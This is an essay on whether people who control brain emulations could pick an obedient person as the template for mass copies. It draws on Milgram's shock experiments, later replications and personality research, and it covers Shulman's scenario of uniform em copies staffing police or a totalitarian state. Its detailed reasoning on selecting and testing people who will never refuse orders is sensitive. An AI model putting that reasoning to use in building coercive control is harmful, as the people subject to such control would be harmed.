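# Selecting obedient people as brain emulation templates

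## What a brain emulation template is, and why controllers might want an obedient one

A brain emulation is a software model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. An emulation would be a computer file that its owners could store, run, stop and copy as often as their hardware allowed. The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote a book about a society of such copies, calls them "ems". The template is the person whose brain is scanned, or the saved scan from which copies are made. The controllers are the people who decide whom to scan and who run the copies.

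Controllers who want their orders obeyed without argument might look for a template who reliably complies. If they found one, they could in principle fill a whole organisation with copies that never refuse. Whether they could find one is largely a question about ordinary people, so most of the evidence comes from psychology, personnel selection and political economy.

### From a living brain to a running copy

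*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages in emulating a brain. Researchers first record the living brain's activity to learn how its neurons behave. Then they map its wiring, a process that destroys the brain. They fix the dead brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, image each section and trace the connections by computer. Finally, they build a model in which simulated neurons, connected according to the map, reproduce the recorded activity. To act, the model also needs a real or virtual body that provides sensory input and carries out its movements.

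Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches what the original does, from an emulation, which does so by reproducing the internal causes of the original's behavior. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style and opinions but would probably invent an answer about a childhood memory that the diary left out. The distinction matters for obedience because an order to do something terrible is usually one the template never faced in life, and a model of past habits would be a poor guide to what that person would have done.

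Scientists are far from being able to emulate a human brain. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses, the junctions between neurons, is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The largest complete map, which Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*, covers a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons. A human brain has around 86 billion, and mapping all its synapses is far beyond technical and economic reach, according to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?*, which summarises a 2026 review. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation "likely a few decades away". A Stanford project announced in November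 2026 will train an AI model on brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), but such imaging cannot pick out single neurons.

Even the claim to have emulated a fruit fly is disputed. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems said, in Andregg's *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), that a simple model built on the fly's wiring could drive a virtual fly body. Two weeks later, other researchers showed that a network built on a worm's wiring could also drive a fly body, as The Transmitter reported in *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that a model has reproduced the animal. Controllers of a human emulation would have a harder problem, because they would need to know that the person's dispositions had survived the scan.

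### One person's dispositions in every copy

An employer who hires a hundred people gets a hundred different temperaments. If each person independently has a 5% chance of being someone who would refuse a certain order, the chance that all hundred would comply is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If the employer instead runs a hundred copies of one person drawn from the same population, and the copies respond alike, the chance is 95%.

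Copying one person also creates a risk for the controllers. If each person has a 5% chance of refusing, about five of a hundred separate employees would refuse, and the employer could replace them. With a hundred copies of one person, there is a 5% chance that the whole workforce refuses at once, because a mistake in choosing the template affects every copy.

The real position would lie between these two cases, because copies have different experiences once they start running and may come to differ. A single template may also not be enough. Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, points out that copies adapted to different tasks may have no easy way to merge again into one mind, and that the copy with the best average over many tasks may be much worse at each than a specialist. Controllers who wanted specialists from, say, twenty different people would have to choose well twenty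 times. If each choice had a 95% chance of being right, the chance of getting all twenty right would be about 36%.

### The problem of people who can refuse

A ruler who wants to tax a province or clear a square of protesters has to get other people to do it. Those people can refuse, stall, leak the plan or change sides, and a ruler who expects this has a reason not to give certain orders. Pay, promotion and punishment make refusal less likely, but they use up resources, and the people the ruler depends on can still refuse.

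Slave owners held far more power over their workers than most governments do, but still had to bargain with them. Hanson's review of the economics of slavery, *The Future of Slavery* on Overcoming Bias, describes owners using close control and the threat of pain for work such as rowing galleys or picking cotton. Owners more often allowed discretion and some income to slaves who could easily escape or commit sabotage, and to those whose jobs were complex and depended on motivation. Much of the work of an army or a ministry is similarly complex, so coercing the copies would be less efficient than choosing a template who complies willingly.

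Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes what a state could do with such copies. A saved emulation has particular motives and loyalties, which every copy shares when it starts. Controllers could study those loyalties by testing copies. To keep experience from changing them, controllers would run each copy for a short period and then replace it with a fresh copy of the same saved state. Billions of copies could then staff an "ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force", perhaps with one copy to watch each of the other residents.

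Shulman argues that the same staff could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction, uphold a liberal democratic constitution, or maintain a permanent totalitarian state, depending on who selected them and for what purpose. Two states that distrusted each other could send joint teams of inspectors, each made up of copies that both sides had reason to trust. Shulman recommends that people shape the first emulations "in benevolent directions, through careful selection, testing, and cultivation".

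An emulated police officer who is reset to the same saved state each morning remembers nothing of yesterday's case. For longer jobs, Shulman proposes saving a new state once the copy has learned what it needs, and making further copies from that one. But the new state would also include the effects of the copy's experiences, which could have changed its loyalties, so the controllers would have to check those loyalties again.

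A second difficulty is that the copies may be loyal to their shared aims rather than to a ruler. Shulman's "superorganism" is a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves, and consent to deletion, for aims they share. This devotion amounts to obedience to a particular ruler only if those aims include doing what the ruler says, and a million copies with the same values could just as well agree that the ruler has betrayed them.

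Hanson doubts the larger claim that groups of this kind would come to dominate. He argues in the Overcoming Bias reply that shared values take substantial resources to maintain, and that contracts and property rights already secure most of the gains from cooperation. He also notes that successful organisations achieve strong loyalty on small scales but much less on large ones. These are good reasons to doubt that uniform copies would win in an open market. They apply less to a ruler who would accept a less efficient army in exchange for one that does not refuse orders.

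### Who would be available to scan

Controllers can choose only among people they are able to scan. In Hanson's account on Overcoming Bias, the first brain emulations come from destructive scans of high-earning volunteers at the peak of their careers, in a world that still forbids slavery. Destructive scans of the most promising young children follow soon afterwards.

The first group of candidates is small, and each requirement makes it smaller. If 10,000 people have the skills the controllers need, and one in a hundred of them would agree to a scan that destroys the brain, 100 candidates remain. The most compliant tenth of those is ten people. Nobody knows the true proportions, but finding someone with one-in-a-thousand compliance would require about a thousand willing candidates.

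Willingness to be scanned depends partly on whether people think they would survive it. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer toward the view that the person dies. Volunteers would come mostly from people who think they would survive, and they might be unusual in other ways.

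Whether people volunteer also depends on what they expect afterwards. Hanson's volunteers do not expect to become slaves. If the controllers announced that they were looking for someone whose copies would never refuse an order, many capable people would presumably stay away. If the controllers hid this, recruits would have agreed to something else, and a template who discovered the deception would, like every copy, have a new reason to disobey.

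The controllers would have more years to influence a child's character, but much less evidence to judge it by. A child has no career record and has rarely had to decide whether to obey an order to do something seriously wrong.

A state willing to scan prisoners or conscripts could escape some of these limits, but the people it scanned would have a grievance against it. The size of the pool may also matter less over time. Hanson observes that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single productive em could fill a whole slave sector. A controller would therefore need only one suitable scan to start, whether it was freely given, bought or stolen.

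### Obedience, loyalty, conscience and docility

Writers on this subject often treat obedience, loyalty, conscience and docility as one thing. Obedience is doing what an authority orders, including what one would not do unasked. Loyalty is an attachment to a person, group or cause. Conscience here means the disposition to refuse an order one judges seriously wrong, even if one suffers for it. Docility is a general readiness to yield to other people.

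Obedience, loyalty, docility and a weak conscience are different traits, and a person can easily have one without the others. A loyal general may disobey an order because he believes it will ruin the leader who gave it. Someone without much conscience may carry out a massacre for a ruler, then join a coup against him for a better offer. A docile clerk gives way to the minister and, later the same day, to the minister's rival. A soldier with a strong conscience may be the most reliable person in the unit for twenty years because no one in that time gives an order the soldier considers seriously wrong.

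Psychologists commonly describe personality by five broad traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and other negative feelings). Docility is the hardest of the four to place among these traits. The Overcoming Bias post on slavery reports that Hanson found docility grouped with submissiveness and dependence under "passivity". Passivity correlated most strongly with neuroticism, and also with higher agreeableness and lower openness. So if controllers choose docile people for emulation, as the economist Bryan Caplan predicts, they would tend to get anxious ones.

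Conscientiousness covers diligence, orderliness and a sense of duty. It differs from conscience, because an official can apply all three traits to carrying out a cruel order.

The controllers want someone who will obey them over a very wide range of orders. Testing for loyalty or for a lack of conscience is not enough to find such a person. A loyal person will obey only until they disagree with the controllers about what the cause requires. Someone without a conscience has one less motive for refusing, but may still refuse out of self-interest, fear or ambition.

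### Correlation and base rate

Judging such tests requires understanding correlation. A correlation, written *r*, is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. At 1 they rise together in a straight line, at -1 one falls in a straight line as the other rises, and at 0 they have no straight-line relation. If scores on a questionnaire correlate at 0.3 with obedience, and both follow the usual bell curve, about 60% of the people who score above average on the questionnaire will also be above average in obedience, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. At a correlation of 0.5, the figure is about 67%. These are tendencies across many people, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the one person chosen as a template will be obedient.

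A base rate is how common a behaviour is in a group before anyone selects from it. A test might catch nine in ten of the people who would refuse an order, and wrongly reject one in ten of those who would comply. If 1,000 people take the test and 10 of them would refuse, 892 pass, including one refuser. If 500 of the 1,000 would refuse, 500 pass, including 50 refusers. Controllers who picked their template at random from those who passed the same test would have about a 1 in 900 chance of picking a refuser in the first group and a 1 in 10 chance in the second.

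## How far obedience depends on the situation: the Milgram experiments

The best-known evidence on how many ordinary people would refuse a harmful order comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments, which he ran between August 1961 and May 1962, almost all at Yale University. He varied the setting, and the share of people who obeyed ranged from almost none to almost all. A template who obeys in one setting may therefore refuse in another.

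### The procedure

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) described the first version of the experiment. Forty men aged 20 to 50 volunteered for what they believed was a study of memory. Milgram paid each man $4.50 and told them they could keep the money whatever happened after they arrived.

Each man met an experimenter in a grey technician's coat and a second volunteer, who was really an accountant working for Milgram. The participant and the accountant drew slips of paper to decide who would be the "teacher" and who the "learner". Both slips had "Teacher" written on them, so the participant always got that role. He then saw the learner strapped into a chair in the next room, with an electrode on his wrist. The experimenter said the shocks could be extremely painful but would cause no permanent tissue damage.

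The teacher sat at a machine with 30 switches, which went from 15 volts to 450 in steps of 15. The labels ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and finally "XXX". He felt a real 45-volt shock as a sample. Then he tested the learner's memory for pairs of words, and after each wrong answer he had to give a shock one step stronger than the last. The learner received no shocks and followed a script, with about three wrong answers for every right one. In this version he did not protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then fell silent. The experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer and carry on.

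If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four prods in order, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused after the fourth, the session ended and Milgram counted him as disobedient.

The experimenter used only words to keep the men in the experiment, and 26 of the 40 (65%) went all the way to 450 volts. Of the 14 who refused, five stopped after the 300-volt shock and four after the 315-volt shock.

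Almost nobody had expected this result. Milgram asked 14 psychology students at Yale to predict it, and on average they thought 1.2% of people would go to the end. In *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram reports that psychiatrists predicted about one in a thousand. These wrong predictions would give controllers reason to worry if they relied on expert intuition to judge who would obey.

Many of the men who obeyed were distressed. They sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their flesh, and some kept obeying even as they said it was wrong. So a candidate's sincere disapproval of an order is weak evidence that he would refuse it.

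### What happened when Milgram changed the setting

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, most with 40 participants and some with 20. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry compiled the results in *Meta-Milgram* (2014) and checked them against Milgram's handwritten data sheets. The table gives the versions that matter most for choosing a template.

| Version | Went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, only pounds on the wall | 26 of 40 | 65% |
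| Learner in the next room, cries out and protests | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Experimenter leaves and tells the teacher to continue | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Someone else presses the switches | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
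| Teacher chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |
| Learner mentions heart trouble | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Heart trouble, different actors | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| Heart trouble, in an ordinary office in Bridgeport | 19 of 40 | 47.5% |

The closer the learner was, the fewer people obeyed. In the most remote version, a pilot study where the learner gave no response, almost every teacher went to 450 volts, according to Scientific American. Compared with the version in which the learner cried out from the next room, obedience fell by 40 percentage points when the experimenter left and by more than 50 when two fellow teachers, both actors, refused to continue. When teachers could choose the level, only one in 40 went to the top. Few of the people who obeyed in other versions can therefore have wanted to hurt the learner.

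The Bridgeport office is weak evidence that people obeyed because of Yale's prestige, though textbooks often cite it for this. Obedience fell from 65% at Yale to 47.5% at the office, but it also fell to 50% at Yale itself when Milgram changed the actors, which leaves a difference of one person in 40. With groups this small, a gap of up to about 20 points can easily arise by chance. When Haslam and colleagues analysed the versions together, they found no significant effect of the office. In a 2025 replication by Grzyb and colleagues, neither the location nor the stated purpose of the study made a significant difference, according to FORRT's *Replicating Milgram*, an entry in a register of replications.

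### Why people refuse at 150 volts

In most versions the learner protested much earlier than in the first one. In the script Milgram published in *Obedience to Authority* (1974), the learner grunts at 75 volts, complains at 120, demands to be let out at 150 and screams in agony at 285.

*Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Packer, 2008) compared eight of the experiments and found that people were most likely to refuse at 150 volts in every one. Experiments with lower overall obedience had more refusals at 150 volts, and this was true of no other voltage. Refusal did not become more likely as the learner's cries of pain grew.

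The likely reason is that at 150 volts the learner, who until then has only shown discomfort, asks to be let go. A teacher who continues is shocking someone who no longer consents. The first version of the experiment fits this explanation. The learner gave no sign of wanting to stop before 300 volts, and nobody refused before then. Nine of the 14 refusals came at 300 or 315 volts. A candidate with a long record of carrying out unpleasant orders may never have faced a victim who asked to be let go.

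The psychologist Jerry Burger used the 150-volt pattern to repeat the experiment without its most distressing part. In Milgram's heart-trouble version, 33 of the 40 participants went past 150 volts, and 26 of those 33 (79%) continued to the end. Burger therefore ended each session just after the learner demanded to be released, once it was clear whether the participant would go on (*Replicating Milgram*, 2009). Uzelac and Yang's textbook chapter *Obedience to Authority* adds that he screened out people whom the experience might harm and told participants several times that they could leave and keep their pay.

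Seventy adults took part. In the basic version, 70% were willing to go past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's, but the difference was not statistically significant. If 79% of that 70% would have continued to 450 volts, full obedience would have been about 55%, though this figure is an extrapolation. Elms (2009), who had been Milgram's research assistant, objected that the short version removes much of the stress that made the original results important.

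Burger also had some participants watch another person refuse first. They obeyed about as often as the other participants, whereas only 10% obeyed in Milgram's version. Milgram used two refusers and Burger used one, so perhaps a single example is not enough. Milgram's figure may also have been unusually low.

### Later replications

Beauvois, Courbet and Oberlé (2012), in *The prescriptive power of the television host*, moved the experiment to a French television studio. Seventy-six people from the Paris area, each paid 40 euros, thought they were trying out a new game show with no prize money. A television weather presenter hosted it in front of about 100 spectators. The participants had to give another contestant, played by an actor, shocks of up to 460 volts for wrong answers.

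In the standard version, 26 of 32 people (81%) went to the end. In another, a production assistant rushed on stage at 120 volts and asked for the game to stop because it was immoral. The host brushed her protest aside, and 14 of 19 people (74%) still went to the end. When participants expected the show to go on air, 13 of 18 (72%) went to the end. But when the host left the stage at 80 volts and told the players to continue alone, only 2 of 7 (28%) did.

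Seven people are too few to give a reliable rate. Even if 60% of people would obey with the host gone, a group of seven would include two or fewer obedient people about one time in ten. The researchers also added this version late, after noticing that the assistant's protest had little effect. The result is more believable because Milgram saw a similar drop with 40 people when the experimenter left.

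Researchers in Poland have run several shortened versions since then. Uzelac and Yang report that 90% of participants complied fully in a 2017 study by Doliński and colleagues. In *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, Grzyb and Doliński (2017) told some participants they would later swap places with the learner. The prospect of revenge made no difference, and most people obeyed completely either way.

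Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, tested 80 people. Forty did the usual task, and 36 of them (90%) pressed the 150-volt switch. The other 40 first spent about eight minutes teaching the learner the material, and 31 (77.5%) pressed it. The difference could be due to chance, although the people who had taught the learner needed more prodding. Petrova (2026), in *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication*, describes another study by the same group, also with 80 people in the laboratory. Ninety per cent fully obeyed a male professor and 88% a female one.

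These rates are higher than Burger's 70%, but at least the 2025 figure measures something easier. Burger counted people who were willing to continue after the learner had demanded to leave. Grzyb and Dolinski ended the session when the participant pressed the 150-volt switch, and for ethical reasons they removed the learner's demand to be released, which is the point at which people most often refuse. In Milgram's first version, where the learner was still silent at that stage, all 40 men pressed the 150-volt switch. So the Polish figures don't show that people have become more obedient since the 1960s.

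Such high rates also make refusers hard to study. Doliński and colleagues found that participants were three times as likely to withdraw when the learner was a woman, but too few withdrew for the difference to be significant. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, Caspar (2021) reports that only 27 of about 800 volunteers tested over the years (3.3%) disobeyed, 21 of them to spare the victim.

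Controllers would have the same trouble. If 90% of people obey an order, using it as a test would only narrow 100 candidates to about 90. Even a perfect test could only raise the chance of picking someone who obeys that order from 90% to 100%. That increase would matter a great deal to controllers who planned to make a million copies of one person. But they would need to study many refusers to learn how to spot them, and few people refuse an easy order.

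### Whether the participants believed in the shocks

If Milgram's participants thought the shocks were fake, they were not obeying a harmful order when they went to 450 volts. Milgram was confident that nearly all of them believed the shocks were real. He asked the men in the first version of the experiment how painful the last few shocks had been for the learner, and their average answer was 13.42 on a 14-point scale. But the question is a poor test of doubt because its wording implied that the learner had felt something.

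*Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) draws on other scholars' archival research to argue that Milgram manufactured the familiar story of blind obedience. Lönnqvist says that many participants doubted the shocks were real, that the well-known teaching film played down resistance, and that interviewers pressed participants until they explained their behaviour as obedience. Haslam and colleagues also mention widespread scepticism. They add that, judging by Milgram's own notes, some versions of the experiment were hard to take seriously, and that the experimenter often went beyond the four official prods.

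The effect of these doubts on the result depends on how many participants had them and what those participants did. Suppose ten of the 40 men in the first version saw through the deception, and all ten went to the end because they thought nobody was being hurt. Then 16 of the 30 who believed would have obeyed, or 53% instead of 65%. That would still be far more than anyone predicted. What participants said afterwards cannot settle how many doubted, because a man who has just gone to 450 volts has a good reason to say he never believed the shocks were real.

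One reply to the critics is that the trembling and sweating are hard to explain if most of the men thought they were watching a performance. In the 2025 Polish study, no participant expressed doubt when the researchers questioned them afterwards. In Caspar's experiments the shocks were real, so this doubt doesn't arise, and almost everyone still obeyed. But no ethics committee would approve real shocks as dangerous as Milgram's fake ones, so Caspar's volunteers were obeying a much milder order.

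I think the doubts are good reason to distrust the exact percentages, and much weaker reason to reject the finding that many people obey.

The same uncertainty would affect any test of candidate templates, since someone who suspects a test and plays along gives no evidence of what he would do to a real victim.

### The agentic state

Milgram explained this obedience by proposing that people usually act autonomously and feel responsible for what they do. Under an authority, he thought, they may enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible for the result. *Obedience to Authority* reports that participants typically explained themselves by saying they were only doing what they were told. Milgram thought that smaller pressures, such as politeness, the wish to keep a promise and the awkwardness of walking out, also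 helped keep them obeying.

If Milgram was right, most people can enter this state, and the controllers' main task would be to keep the copies in it.

The evidence for Milgram's theory that obedient people shift responsibility to the authority is mixed. Beauvois and colleagues asked their game-show participants to divide 100 points of responsibility among the people involved. In the three versions where the host stayed, those who obeyed gave the producer about 44 points and themselves 25, while those who refused did the reverse. The theory predicts this result, but participants answered after the event, when those who had obeyed had a motive to blame someone else. The pattern was also weaker in Milgram's own data, where, as Grzyb and Dolinski note, obedient participants held the experimenter only slightly more responsible than themselves.

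Uzelac and Yang point out that many participants tried to help the learner, for instance by stressing the right answer as they read it out. People who felt no responsibility would have little reason to do this. Critics also point out that the fourth prod, the only outright order, always led to refusal, whereas someone in an agentic state should respond well to orders. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that a polite request from an authority can work as a command, and that the fourth prod failed because it contradicted an earlier promise that participants could leave.

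Other psychologists think participants obeyed because they identified with the experimenter's scientific aims, a theory called engaged followership. Participants may instead have dreaded a confrontation. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis in which an average of 55% of participants went to the end in versions where stopping meant defying the experimenter face to face, compared with 11% in versions where it did not. If that explanation is right, a person who never says no to a supervisor in the room might stop obeying when left alone.

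### How much the situation leaves to the person

In all 21 versions of Milgram's experiment that Haslam and colleagues analysed, some people obeyed and others refused, and in 19 the smaller group made up at least a tenth of the participants. These results do not support the common conclusion that the situation explains everything and character hardly matters. Participants all behaved the same way only in the two versions that Haslam and colleagues left out. In those, going to 450 volts would have meant disobeying the experimenter, and all 20 participants in each version stopped.

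Their data also allow a rough estimate of how well the setting predicts who obeys. Of the 740 participants in the 21 versions, 417 refused at some point, so someone who guessed "refuses" every time would be right 56% of the time. Someone who knew each person's version and guessed what the majority did in it would be right for 523 people, or 71%. Knowing the version therefore helps, but 217 people still did the opposite of the majority in theirs. Haslam and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by coding 14 features of the versions. Together, the features scored 0.30 on a scale from 0 (no help in predicting who obeys) to 1 (perfect prediction).

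Character may not explain all the differences between participants that the setting leaves unexplained. Some may come from mood, doubts about the shocks, or what the experimenter happened to say that day. The figures also depend on how widely Milgram varied the setting. If he had run only one version, the setting would have explained none of the differences. Controllers whose copies all did the same job under the same supervision would be closer to that case than controllers who used copies in many different settings.

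Obedience differed so much between versions of the experiment that a single test can predict only so much about how someone will behave in other situations. With the learner crying out in the next room, 62.5% of people obeyed while the experimenter was present and 22.5% when he left. Even if everyone who obeys alone also obeys under supervision, only 36% of the people who pass a supervised test would obey alone, so controllers who picked a template from them at random would have at least a 64% chance of choosing someone who refuses when the supervisor leaves. If Milgram is right that only 10% of people obey after seeing two colleagues refuse, the chance of choosing someone who would refuse in that situation is at least 84%.

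Controllers could also use the situation to increase obedience, since they would design the setting in which the copies work. Milgram got 92.5% obedience from unselected people by having someone else press the shock switches. But that arrangement needs someone who will press them, and in an organisation staffed entirely by copies of one template, that would have to be a copy too.

Milgram put each participant through only one version of the experiment, so his results cannot show whether the same people tend to be the obedient ones in every setting. If they do, controllers could test candidates under the hardest conditions, keep the few who obey, and expect them to obey under easier ones. Otherwise, controllers would learn little from one test about how a person would behave elsewhere.

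## Which personality traits go with obedience

If the same people tend to obey in many settings, controllers could look for the traits those people share. Psychologists have searched for these traits by having people take part in an obedience experiment and fill out a personality questionnaire. Authoritarian attitudes predict obedience most consistently. Some evidence, mostly from one small French study, also suggests that diligent and agreeable people obey more.

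### The five-factor model

The five-factor model scores each person on conscientiousness, neuroticism, agreeableness, extraversion and openness. Agreeable people are warm, cooperative and reluctant to upset others, extraverts are sociable and energetic, and people high in openness are imaginative, broad-minded and interested in art. Researchers usually measure the traits by asking people how well a list of adjectives or statements describes them. Most people score near the middle on each trait, so the model doesn't sort them into types.

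Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm*, expected agreeableness and conscientiousness to go with obedience. Agreeable people avoid breaking norms and readily do what others expect. One standard version of the Big Five model counts compliance as a component of agreeableness. Conscientious people tend to follow rules and meet other people's demands. The other three traits have no obvious connection to obedience.

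The prediction also fitted the philosopher Hannah Arendt's famous portrait of Adolf Eichmann, a Nazi official who helped organise the Holocaust. Reporting on his trial, she described him as a thoroughly normal man who behaved well towards his family and friends. Later historical work disputes that portrait, but psychologists can use ordinary people to test Arendt's idea that harmful obedience doesn't require cruelty.

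### Authoritarianism among Milgram's participants

Milgram collected little information about personality himself. His assistant, Elms, invited 40 participants back to Yale several months after their sessions for about two hours of interviews and tests each. Elms and Milgram published the results in 1966. Elms explains in *Obedience Lite* (2009) that he chose 20 people who had gone to 450 volts even in the settings with the strongest reasons to stop, and 20 who had refused even in those with the weakest.

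The two groups did not differ significantly on any standard scale of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that clinicians use to assess mental disorders. But the obedient participants scored higher on the F scale, a separate questionnaire from 1950 meant to measure authoritarian tendencies. Their life histories and their attitudes to the experimenter, the learner and Yale also looked more authoritarian.

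Elms was disappointed not to find more dramatic differences. But with only 20 people in each group, two averages must differ by about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed moderate differences.

Comparing only the most and least obedient people also makes a trait look more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose scores on a questionnaire correlate at 0.3 with obedience in the whole population, and both follow a bell curve. If researchers study only the most obedient quarter and the least obedient quarter, they will find a correlation of about 0.39. Controllers would choose from the full range of candidates, so the 0.3 correlation would apply to them.

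Elms says the defiant participants in this study scored higher on a scale of social responsibility, while Bègue and colleagues say the obedient ones did. Elms ran the tests, so his account is probably right. He adds that the way psychologists built the scale doesn't make clear why high scorers would defy an authority. Responsible people may have felt a duty to the learner as well as to the experimenter.

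Elms and Milgram also tried to predict obedience by watching participants during the experiment. Elms saw about 100 of them from behind a two-way mirror, and the two men competed to guess who would go to the end. They learned to recognise points after which a particular person was likely to continue, but their guesses never became fully accurate. Controllers who relied on interviews would have less evidence than Elms and Milgram, who were watching people already under pressure.

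Milgram suggested that no single trait might stand out because a setting may make many people obey by appealing to different motives in different people. One person may be afraid of making a scene, another may admire scientists, and a third may hate leaving a job unfinished. A questionnaire about any one of these motives would then identify only some of the people who obey.

### Locus of control, empathy and the desire for control

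In 1991, the psychologist Thomas Blass reviewed the early research on obedience, including its relation to locus of control. People with an internal locus of control believe that their own actions largely determine what happens to them, while people with an external one give more credit to circumstances and other people. Blass reanalysed data from a 1966 study and found signs that people with an internal locus dropped out earlier. But the evidence on this trait is contradictory overall, according to *Factors affecting obedience*, a teaching resource from Psychology Rocks.

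Burger measured two other traits in his shortened replication of Milgram's experiment. The first was empathic concern, the tendency to feel sympathy for people in trouble. More empathic participants hesitated and needed prompting sooner, but they were no more likely to refuse. The second was the desire to control events in one's own life. In the basic version of the experiment, participants who refused scored higher on this trait than those who continued, but the difference disappeared when participants first saw someone else refuse. Burger claimed only "some evidence" that the two traits affected how people responded.

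Elms suspects that some of the easily upset volunteers whom Burger screened out would have refused. If they were also unusually empathic, excluding them would make empathy look less important than it is.

Even without screening, a general tendency to sympathise may barely predict refusal. Le and Caspar, in *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, cite a 2017 study in which empathy scores had no effect on obedience. They contrast it with a 2023 experiment in which participants obeyed less when led to believe that the learner's values were very similar to their own. Le and Caspar suggest that an empathic person may feel for the experimenter as well as the victim, and may not want to spoil the study by refusing. If so, controllers would gain little by choosing an unfeeling template, and an empathic one could become harder to command after getting to know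 the victims.

### The game-show participants eight months later

Bègue and colleagues followed up with people who had taken part in the fake French game show. They left out those in the version where the host walked off the stage, because no authority was present. About eight months after the show, interviewers telephoned the other participants and offered them 20 euros to take part in what they presented as an opinion poll. The interviewers did not mention the show. Thirty-five men and 31 women answered.

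Participants rated how well 40 adjectives described them, and placed themselves on a ten-point scale from the extreme left to the extreme right. The researchers compared these answers with the highest shock each person had given.

| Measure | Correlation with highest shock | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.34 | 0.11 to 0.54 |
| Being further to the political right | 0.32 | 0.11 to 0.51 |
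| Agreeableness | 0.26 | 0.03 to 0.47 |
| Neuroticism | 0.08 | -0.15 to 0.30 |
| Extraversion | 0.03 | -0.22 to 0.29 |
| Openness | -0.03 | -0.26 to 0.21 |

The interval shows the range of true correlations that fit the data reasonably well. For conscientiousness, it runs from a correlation almost useless to controllers to one that would help them a great deal. It is wide partly because few people refused. In the three versions that the researchers combined, 53 of the 69 participants went to the end, so the correlations depend heavily on how the people who refused, 16 at most, described themselves.

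A study this small also tends to exaggerate the links it finds. With 66 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.24 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation for agreeableness were 0.15, the study could have detected it only if chance had raised the measured figure to about 0.24 or higher. Because the study tested five traits, there would be about a 23% chance of at least one appearing to be linked to obedience even if none were. Under the usual strict correction for five tests, conscientiousness remains significant and agreeableness does not. In favour of the result, Bègue and colleagues predicted both links in advance, and both traits still predicted obedience in a model that included all five.

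Another error has the opposite effect, because a short list of adjectives measures a trait imprecisely and so makes its correlations look weaker. Correcting for the imprecision of the conscientiousness scale would raise the correlation from 0.34 to about 0.41. Controllers with time to study each candidate could measure the trait better than a telephone interviewer could, and might get closer to 0.41.

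Another problem is that participants described their personalities only after the show. Someone who has shocked a stranger on stage may later want to see himself as dutiful and kind, and describe himself that way. Bègue and colleagues think this is unlikely to have mattered much, because the traits are fairly stable and eight months had passed, but they can't rule it out without scores from before the show.

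The researchers also measured political activism by asking about signing petitions, attending lawful demonstrations, joining unofficial strikes and occupying buildings or factories. People who said they might do these things got partial credit. Activism had no clear link to obedience in the whole group. Women who were more active or willing to be gave lower shocks (a correlation of 0.38 in magnitude), but there was no relation among men.

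The finding about women is weak, because with 31 women and 35 men, the gap between the two correlations could easily be due to chance. Bègue and colleagues also describe the activism scale as giving higher scores for more activism, but its correlation with the size of the shocks is positive, which would mean that activists obeyed more. Their interpretation makes sense only if they reversed the scale before the analysis. They probably did, because otherwise the same figures would also mean that activists in the sample leaned to the right.

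Based on these data, controllers have little reason to rely on a candidate's record of protest, even though such a record is hard to fake and often public.

### Right-wing authoritarianism and respect for authority

Modern researchers have largely replaced the F scale with questionnaires on right-wing authoritarianism. These measure three attitudes that tend to go together: submission to established authority, attachment to convention, and hostility towards people who deviate from it. In a typical item, respondents say whether old-fashioned values still show the best way to live.

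Le and Caspar gave one of these questionnaires to 70 people in Ghent, Belgium, whose average age was 24. The participants worked in pairs and took turns giving each other real, mildly painful shocks on the hand. Each person received 96 recorded orders from the experimenter, 64 of them to give a shock, and watched the other person's hand twitch on a screen. On average, participants refused about a third of the orders to shock (22.4% of all trials). Some never refused, and others refused almost every time.

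That spread makes the experiment better for finding traits linked to obedience than one in which 90% of people obey. People who scored higher on right-wing authoritarianism refused less often, with a correlation of -0.42. So did people who said they give more weight to respect for authority when judging right and wrong (-0.41).

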